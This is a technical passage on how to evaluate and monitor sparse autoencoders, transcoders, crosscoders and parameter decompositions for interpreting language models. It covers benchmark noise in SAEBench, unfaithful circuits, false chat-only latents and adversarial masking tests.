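At 25 million tokens, reconstruction and several benchmark scores were already close to the reference. Benchmark scores, like the loss, can therefore level off before the dictionary stops changing.

How to handle differences between runs depends on the claim. Someone who wants to steer a model with one latent should check that this latent recurs across runs, but a claim about a group of latents only requires their subspace to be reproducible.

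### Aligned training

Some disagreement may come from freedom that training does not need. In an ordinary SAE, a latent's encoder direction $e_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ can drift apart. Brzozowski and Chung's aligned training forces their dot product to be 1. The optimiser adjusts a free vector $a_i$, and the code computes the encoder from it:

$$e_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\,d_i$$

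If $d_i$ is (1, 0) and $a_i$ is (0.4, 0.3), the formula adds 0.6 times $d_i$ and gives $e_i$ = (1, 0.3). Because the encoder and decoder don't have to be identical, the encoder can still point in a different direction from the decoder to avoid interference from other features.

The idea came from newer SAEs, where the dot products cluster near 1 and near 0, as they did in Anthropic's 2023 SAE. Latents with dot products near 1 were more likely to have a close match in a second SAE (correlation 0.65) and were somewhat easier to interpret (correlation 0.32).

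For TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, aligned runs were closer to each other than ordinary runs were throughout training. Aligned training also left almost no dead latents and improved reconstruction in most comparisons. The stability result is promising, but it covers only one layer of one model and uses nearest neighbours, which can hide duplicates. The only test of the latents' usefulness was spurious correlation removal, which has proved to be one of the least reliable benchmarks.

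### What SAEBench measures, and how noisily

SAEBench is the standard collection of tests for SAEs on language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin ran SAEBench's main tests five times on one published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the tests' random seed, so any spread in the scores is noise.

| Test | What it asks | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
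| Sparse probing, 1 latent | Can one latent detect a labelled concept? (5 datasets) | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | Can five latents together detect it? | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | The same as one-latent probing, with 113 datasets and better-tuned probes | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | Does a written description predict when a latent fires? | 0.839 | 0.016 |
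| RAVEL | Can latents edit one fact about a city, say, and leave the others alone? | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), 10 latents | Does deleting gender latents stop a biased classifier from using gender to guess a profession? | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), 50 latents | Does deleting one profession's latents harm only that profession's classifier? | 0.094 | 0.083 |

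The last column is the gap that two SAEs need, with one test each, before noise becomes an unlikely explanation at the 95% level. If $s$ is the standard deviation over the five repeats, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. With only five repeats, $s$ is itself uncertain, so the multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96:

$$\Delta^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

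For one-latent probing, $s$ is 0.009 and $\Delta^*$ is 0.035. For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself.

### Scores that fall as the SAE improves

Chanin also trained four SAEs for 1.5 billion tokens each, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, and tested 28 snapshots of each. Most scores rose during training, as they should, but SCR with ten latents, the standard setting, fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. The larger drop was 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the run, three times SCR's smallest reliable difference. TPP rose with ten latents, but with 50 or more latents it fell for all four SAEs. Using these falling scores to decide when to stop would have ended training early.

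Chanin built artificial versions of three of the tests on *SynthSAEBench* data to check them against known features, then applied them to 35 SAEs of five types, each at seven levels of L0. For each test, a rank correlation shows whether SAEs with better decoder directions scored higher.

| Test | Few latents | Many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for single features | 0.70 (1 latent) | 0.49 (16 latents) |
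| Probing for combinations of features | 0.48 (1 latent) | 0.87 (16 latents) |
| TPP | −0.03 (10 latents) | 0.60 (500 latents) |
| SCR | 0.65 (10 latents) | −0.64 (500 latents) |

Probing did well overall, but with 16 latents nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, which leaves little room to tell good SAEs apart. On SCR with ten latents, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although the metric otherwise looks acceptable at that setting. Chanin advises against using SCR or TPP. This check could not cover automated interpretability or RAVEL, which need real text or a real language model.

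Two damaged copies of a real SAE show which failures each test can detect. One has its decoder directions shuffled among the latents, and the other has random weights but the same L0 as the original.

| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
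| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

Probing and automated interpretability use only the encoder, so, as expected, they did not detect the ruined decoder at all. RAVEL detects it immediately, but SAEBench's version works only for Gemma models. SCR also detects it, so it may still be useful on other models for spotting a broken decoder, though not for ranking SAEs that work. The right-hand column is also a useful reference for setting alarm thresholds. Random weights scored 0.74 on probing here, which might otherwise seem like a respectable score.

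### The steadiest metrics and the most relevant ones

Researchers usually compare SAEs that differ in one setting. Chanin imitated this with four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, which differed only in how many nested widths each training step used, and trained each from three seeds. For every metric, the scores vary for three reasons, and the useful part is the share due to the variant:

$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{snapshot}}}$$

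$V_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance between training seeds of the same variant, and $V_{\text{snapshot}}$ is the variance between snapshots of the same run. Pure noise would almost never give a share above 20%. Only 7 of 34 metrics exceeded it:

| Metric | Share due to the variant |
|---|---|
| Fraction of latents alive | 78% |
| Cosine similarity of reconstruction and activation | 40% |
| Explained variance | 39% |
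| Mean squared error | 39% |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 27% |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 25% |
| RAVEL | 25% |

The paper calls the top four "core reconstruction metrics", although one of them counts dead latents. For one-latent sparse probing, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance and the training seed for 71%. A different variant scored best with each of the three seeds.

Reconstruction error is therefore the steadiest signal, but the least informative about whether the latents are right. Tests that measure this more directly often can't rank SAEs at all. In this experiment, the variant with the fewest nested widths had the lowest reconstruction error in all three seeds, as expected, since nesting makes reconstruction worse. Five-latent sae-probes consistently ranked a different variant first.

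Most of the benchmarks are therefore better suited to detecting problems than to choosing between similar SAEs. A score far below that of a comparable published SAE, or close to that of a random one, is worth investigating.

### A worked decision

Suppose SAE A scores 0.742 on one-latent sparse probing and SAE B scores 0.722. The gap of 0.020 is below the smallest reliable difference of 0.035. If the two SAEs were equally good, noise alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five, so the result does not justify choosing A.

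Repeating the test narrows the uncertainty. With $S$ test seeds per SAE, the smallest reliable difference becomes

$$\Delta^*_S = t_{2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{S}}$$

where $t_{2S-2}$ is the 95% value of the t-distribution with $2S-2$ degrees of freedom. This gives 0.020 for three seeds and 0.013 for five. (The paper quotes smaller multiples of $s$ for repeated tests than its own formula gives.) If the average gap is still 0.020 after five tests of each SAE, A is probably better on this test. At 20 to 40 minutes per test on an H100 GPU, the eight extra tests take about three to five hours.

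Switching to sae-probes is quicker, at 5 to 15 minutes per SAE once the activations are stored, and a gap of 0.004 is enough. These thresholds come from one published SAE, though, and the noise varied by up to a factor of about two across the four SAEs Chanin tested, so a gap of 0.005 would still be doubtful.

A clear gap on sae-probes is enough to choose between two finished SAEs for probing. It doesn't show that A's training method is better, because none of these repeats involved a new training run. Showing that requires at least three training seeds per method, and A's method should win by more than the spread between its own seeds. If the sae-probes gap disappears, it is sensible to choose the SAE that reconstructs better at the same L0, or the one whose latents someone has already interpreted.

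## Monitoring transcoders, crosscoders and parameter decompositions

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network. Transcoders are meant to explain how a layer computes its output, crosscoders how two models differ, and parameter decompositions what the weights do. Most of the SAE dashboard also applies to these methods, but each involves an extra claim that the dashboard does not test.

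| Method | What it decomposes | What carries over | New way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | A layer's computation, from input to output | Explained variance, L0, frequencies, dead latents | It produces the right output by a different route |
| Crosscoder | The activations of two models together | The same, with a reconstruction score for each model | A shared latent looks specific to one model |
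| Parameter decomposition | The network's weights | Rise in loss, L0 and dead counts, all with new definitions | The network needs parts that the decomposition calls unimportant |

### Transcoders

A transcoder reads the input $x$ of an MLP, the block of neurons in each transformer layer that processes each token separately, and predicts the MLP's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses this wider, sparser substitute for the MLP to trace how features in one layer produce features in the next. The reconstruction error is $\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|^2$, where $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's output.

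Comparing a latent's encoder and decoder directions isn't useful in a transcoder, because the encoder reads the MLP's input and the decoder writes to its output. For example, there is no particular value that the dot product of the two directions should have in a healthy transcoder. The decoder bias can't centre the input either, so if the input has a large mean, the training code has to subtract it separately.

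*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) adds a linear map from input to output to a transcoder. These "skip transcoders" had a better trade-off between interpretability and the rise in cross-entropy. The linear map can explain part of the output even if every latent is dead, so the baseline for explained variance should be the score of the best linear map alone.

### Error terms and graph scores in circuit tracing

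In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes cross-layer transcoders trained with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The loss sums the squared errors of all layers. Layers with large outputs can dominate this sum, so it helps to plot explained variance for each layer separately.

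The most demanding output test replaces every MLP at once. With the largest transcoder on the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the match on ordinary text is probably higher. Errors compound in this test because earlier reconstructions distort the inputs to later layers' latents.

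To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. It keeps the original attention patterns and normalisation factors, and adds back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct at each layer and token. This correction makes its output match the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder is good.

The attribution graph for the prompt shows how strongly tokens, latents and these error terms influence each other and the output. An error node has no incoming edges, since nothing in the graph explains it. Two scores summarise how much of the graph depends on such nodes, after rescaling the absolute strengths of the edges into each node to add up to 1:

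- The **replacement score** is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens through latents, instead of starting at an error node.
- The **completeness score** is the average share of a node's input that does not come directly from error nodes. Each node counts in proportion to its influence on the output.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error node, and the latent gets 75% of its input from tokens and 25% from an earlier error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.60. The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75)/1.8, or 0.78. It is higher because it counts the latent's full effect on the output as explained, including the part that comes from the earlier error node.

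On the 18-layer model, the replacement score was 0.37 for a set of single-layer transcoders and 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder with the same number of latents. The average path from token to output was also shorter with the cross-layer transcoder, at 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. But both scores measure only how much is missing from the graph. A transcoder that made no errors would get perfect scores even if it worked in a completely different way from the network.

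### How a transcoder can match the output by a different route

A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread studies this with a network that computes the absolute value of each input, using one neuron for positive values and one for negative. Problems occur when the training data repeat certain points.

Suppose there are three inputs and the point (1, 1, 1) is common, while every other sample has a single nonzero input, which is 1 or −1. A TopK transcoder with $k$ = 1 could copy the network's six neurons, but it would then get only one of the three outputs right on the common point. Adding a seventh latent whose encoder and decoder directions are both (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) fixes this. On the common point, this latent has the largest pre-activation, 1.73, and reproduces the output perfectly. On the other samples, one of the six copied latents has a larger pre-activation and fires instead.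 Reconstruction is now perfect and no latent is dead, although the network has no neuron for the common point. If the input changes to (−1, 1, 1), the network still outputs (1, 1, 1), but the seventh latent no longer fires and the transcoder gets two of the three outputs wrong.

Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a toy network of logical operations to show that they can replace a chain of steps with a sum of single steps. If layer 1 computes "A and B" and layer 2 copies the result to the output, an accurate description needs one latent in each layer. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use a single layer-1 latent that writes to both layers, which halves L0. Erasing the result between the layers then changes the real network's output but not the transcoder's prediction. The shorter paths in the 18-layer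 model could therefore be simpler explanations, or they could omit steps that the model performs.

Interventions help distinguish the two. Ameisen and colleagues shifted activations along a latent's direction and checked whether the original network responded as the graph predicted. The results generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations.

A check that takes less compute is to run the transcoder under different conditions. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) replaced all four MLPs of a small language model with transcoders trained on the network's final output. In one version, every transcoder received clean inputs from the original network, and in the other, each received inputs containing the errors of earlier transcoders.

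| Inputs during training | Lowest rise in loss with the same inputs | Rise in loss with the other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| With earlier errors | 0.32 | 1.6–2.2 |

A transcoder that had learned what each MLP does should work about equally well in both conditions. These had learned to depend on particular inputs, in one case by compensating for the other transcoders' errors. Transcoders trained on the network's output one layer at a time were more robust, raising the loss by 0.13–0.19 when inserted one at a time and by 0.56–0.99 when inserted all together. The test needs no new training and would be useful on any transcoder dashboard.

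### Crosscoders and false differences between models

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on the activations of two models, often a base model and the chat model fine-tuned from it. Its encoder takes both models' activations at the same layer and computes one value, $f_j$, for each latent $j$. Each latent has one decoder vector per model, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, which the crosscoder uses to reconstruct that model's activation.

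If a latent is useful only for the chat model, its base vector should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore sort latents by the relative difference in length:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

A value of 0.5 means equal lengths. Values of 0.9 or more, where the base vector is at most a fifth as long as the chat vector, mark a latent as "chat-only". Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this label is often wrong when the crosscoder has an L1 penalty, which takes the form

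$$\lambda \sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

One cause is the same shrinkage that occurs in L1 SAEs. If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, its base contribution can shrink to zero, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage.

The other cause, latent decoupling, arises because the L1 penalty can be the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones. Suppose a concept has the same strength, 2, in both models. A shared latent with two decoder vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, in units of $\lambda$. A chat-only latent plus a base-only latent have a total penalty of 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 and reconstruct the activations equally well. The L1 loss is therefore the same for both solutions, even though the split gives the false impression that each model has a concept of its own.

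To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues use a test called latent scaling. They take a supposed chat-only latent and find the factor $\beta$ by which to multiply its chat contribution to get the best fit to the base activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_n \left\|\beta\, f_j(x_n)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_n)\right\|^2$$

Here $h^{\text{base}}$ is the base model's activation. Dividing the base model's factor by the same factor for the chat model gives the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. Suppose the latent fires on 100 tokens, and the concept is present on all 100 in the chat model and on 70 in the base model, always at equal strength. The ratio is 0.7, so the latent is mostly shared. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model.

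Applying the test separately to the base model's reconstruction and its reconstruction error identifies the cause. If the concept appears in the error, shrinkage has removed it. If it appears in the reconstruction, other latents are supplying it.

BatchTopK removes the pressure behind both errors because it doesn't penalize the length of decoder vectors, and because a split concept takes up two of the limited places for active latents instead of one. The next table gives the number of latents labelled as specific to the fine-tuned model and the share of those labels that were false (ratio above 0.6).

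| Fine-tuned model | L1 | False | BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

It was hard to tell from the standard statistics that two thirds of one crosscoder's main findings were false. On Gemma's chat model, both crosscoders had an L0 of around 100, and the L1 version explained about 84% of the variance, compared with 88% for the BatchTopK version.

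For Gemma's chat model, BatchTopK had 301 latents with ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for L1, so its smaller numbers do not mean that it finds fewer real differences. At least 167 of the 301 fell short of the 0.9 cut-off for decoder lengths, so the label now excludes real cases rather than including false ones.

An intervention by Minder and colleagues supports the remedy. They took the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta$ from each crosscoder, added the chat contributions of half of them to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the upper half by $\Delta$ closed 50% of the gap in predictions over the first nine tokens of a response, and the lower half closed only 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower half, but ranking the latents by latent scaling instead worked nearly as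 well as BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured much of the difference between the models, but ranking its latents by decoder length selected the wrong ones.

The initial length of the decoder vectors was crucial for convergence, and the best value differed between models and losses. On Llama 3.1 8B, gradually lowering $k$ from 1,000 to 200 during training prevented dead latents.

Decoder lengths can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making latents look shared when they are not. Some crosscoders share latents between the layers of one model instead of between two models. In these, *fmxcoders* found that decoder lengths were spread evenly over the layers, although only one or two layers drove each latent on average.

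### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition works on the network's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent measures the incoming activation along one direction, $V_c$, and writes the result along another, $U_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

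| Aim | Meaning | How training pursues it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The parts add up to the original weights | A loss on the squared difference between $W$ and the sum |
| Minimality | The network needs as few parts as possible for any one input | A penalty $\sum_c \lvert g_c(x)\rvert^p$ on the parts' estimated importance |
| Simplicity | Each part spans as few matrices and dimensions as possible | No loss, because every subcomponent has one input and one output direction in a single matrix |

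The importance $g_c(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that a separate small network predicts for each subcomponent and input. The minimality penalty alone would push every importance to zero, so training also has to test whether the network really can do without the parts that get a low value. It does this with random masks:

1. Run the original network on an input and keep its output.
2. Predict the importance $g_c$ of every subcomponent.
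3. Draw a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 for each, and set its mask to $m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays fully on, while one with importance 0 gets any strength from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply each subcomponent by its mask, add them up into new weight matrices, and run the network again.
5. Penalise the difference between the two outputs, which for language models is the KL divergence.

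The method repeats the test with one matrix masked at a time, because masking all the matrices at once gives a noisy signal. If the output changes, the gradient raises the importance of the parts responsible or changes the parts themselves.

Scaling subcomponents by random masks catches errors that simply removing them would miss. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that switches off all the subcomponents labelled unimportant together would wrongly pass them. With masks of 0.9 and 0.2, the output changes by 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1. The average squared change over random masks is 1.5.

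*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* recovered the correct parts in toy networks with known mechanisms, including two where its predecessor struggled. Christensen and Smith (2025) found another problem when they adapted the method to transformers. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, they decomposed GPT-2 Small using only two sentences about athletes. With so little data, most of the network is unused, and training can create a new, smaller circuit in the spare parts. The parts can still sum to the original weights, so the faithfulness loss does not reveal the new circuit. To guard against this, they masked random subsets of the layers so that no part could depend on the others always being present.

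### A full language model under random and adversarial masks

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extends the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It splits 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, about 205 of which are important for an average token. The new version, VPD, supplements the random masks with an adversary that adjusts masks step by step to do as much damage as possible. The adversary can weaken a subcomponent only to the extent that the decomposition marks it as unimportant.

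The paper reports the loss on held-out text and, as Gao and colleagues did for GPT-4, converts it into a share of pretraining compute.

| What runs | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, no masks | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance values as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |

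The unmasked result checks little more than whether the parts add up to the original weights. The random-mask result is better evidence, but it overstates how well the decomposition explains the network, because an unimportant part stays on at half strength on average. The 11.8% figure is the relevant one for explaining a prediction using only the important parts. It is still close to the 10% for GPT-4 with a single layer replaced, but the two networks are too different to compare directly.

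The adversarial test is much harder to pass:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At 20 steps the damage is considerable, but the network still produces partly sensible text. At 160 steps the decomposition has failed completely, since some combination of the supposedly unimportant parts is clearly important. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would lead to a divergence of at most 10.8, so the masked network does much worse than uniform guessing.

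Training without an adversary leaves the decomposition even more vulnerable. But the adversary used in training is a poor test of the result, because it keeps its masks from one batch to the next and the decomposition may learn to evade them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore start each evaluation with fresh masks. At the end of training, the divergence was 0.57 with the training adversary and 0.93 with a fresh one. If this gap widens during a run, that would suggest the decomposition is adapting to the training adversary in particular.

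Some of the other curves are easy to game. The score obtained by using the importance values directly as masks is useful only if training does not optimise it. Bushnaq and colleagues found they could make this score almost perfect by adding it to the loss, without capturing more of the network's computation. Christensen and Smith trained on this score, so their very low error on it is weaker evidence than it looks.

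### How much robustness to require

A decomposition should be robust to masking because its explanations of single inputs should be compatible with one another. Otherwise, it could be a lookup table that has one part for every training example and reproduces each output perfectly with only that example's part treated as important. Random or adversarial masks reveal this failure because they partly switch on the parts for other examples.

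Complete robustness to adversarial masks would be too strict a requirement, though, because even a correct decomposition of a network with superposition could fail it. Suppose 1,000 unused subcomponents each add a little noise to an output, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1, so that the total is zero. Random masks typically change the output by about 0.9, but an adversarial mask that removes all the negative ones changes it by 50, even though no single subcomponent matters.

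The evaluation makes this kind of attack harder by requiring the adversary to use the same masks for all 128 sequences in a batch. Noise differs between sequences, so a mask that exploits it on one should have little effect on the rest, while a real flaw should show up on many. A failure under shared masks is therefore more serious than one under masks tuned to a single input.

Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm threshold, but suggest a practical one, which is that the decomposition should withstand the interventions people plan to make. For example, someone who wants to remove a model's knowledge of biology could switch off the relevant parts and check that its predictions on other subjects stay the same. This is a sensible minimum for a known use, but passing it doesn't justify the broader claim that the decomposition explains the network.

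The whole curve of damage against steps is more informative than a single point for comparing runs. The number of steps means little without the step size, since larger steps let the adversary move further. The paper's rule of thumb is to keep the number of steps times the adversary's learning rate at about 2.

### Dead and always-active parts

Only 9,972 of the 38,912 subcomponents were alive, which would be alarming in an SAE. Here, dead subcomponents mostly mean that the experimenter provided more than the network needed. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number provided from half to four times that of the main run, the number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, with similar sparsity and reconstruction. In transcoders, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. More than half of the latents in a 4,000-latent transcoder had several close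 matches in a 32,000-latent transcoder, which suggests that the larger one had split them.

The main run has 9,972 living subcomponents if "living" means having an average importance above one in a million, and at most 7,000 if it means being active at least once per million tokens. The paper recommends plotting the average importances on a logarithmic scale and looking for the sharp drop between living and dead subcomponents. Counting firings is less reliable because many subcomponents have tiny, meaningless importances.

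Always-active parts are not necessarily a fault. Two subcomponents in the second layer's attention were important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Together they make the model attend to the most recent tokens across several attention heads, which is useful almost everywhere. Removing one of the two sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect.

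A part can also be active often because it does two unrelated jobs. VPD discourages this with a penalty that grows slightly faster than a part's frequency, so one part active half the time gets a larger penalty than the total for two parts each active a quarter of the time. Some parts still seem to do one job for positive inputs along $V_c$ and another for negative ones. Reading the examples for each sign separately is a quick way to find them.

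### What masking tests add to the dashboard

Intervening during training does provide a warning that SAE statistics lack. The VPD run looked healthy, with a loss of 2.72 and 205 active parts per token, and only testing with the adversary showed how much some of the supposedly unimportant parts mattered. Random masking would also expose a decomposition with the same problem as the earlier 360-latent dictionary, because many of the silent parts would switch on at once and ruin the output. This test doesn't work on an SAE, because a silent latent contributes nothing to remove.

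VPD also did well when Bushnaq and colleagues changed the inputs as they had for the transcoders. Its loss rose by 0.32–0.42 in every condition. The best transcoders' loss rose less than that in the condition they were trained for, but far more in the others.

However, a decomposition can pass the masking test without being unique. Between training seeds, the input and output directions of VPD's subcomponents had an average nearest-neighbour similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for the decoder directions of ordinary single-layer transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has only one correct set of parts. Even so, a finding about a single subcomponent needs to be checked in a repeat training run, just as a finding about an SAE latent does.

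The published dimensions of the network that predicts importance imply roughly 500 million parameters, several times as many as the model under study. A network that large could perform some of the computation itself through its choice of subcomponents. The masks limit this, but nobody has measured how much remains. Korznikov and colleagues did not run their random controls on any of the methods in this section. A natural control for VPD would be to freeze the subcomponents at random directions and train only the importance network.

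Researchers can already apply the main idea to transcoders and crosscoders without retraining. For a transcoder, they can switch between clean and distorted inputs, then perturb a few latents and compare the response with the real network's. For a crosscoder, they can use latent scaling to check every latent that appears to be specific to one model.
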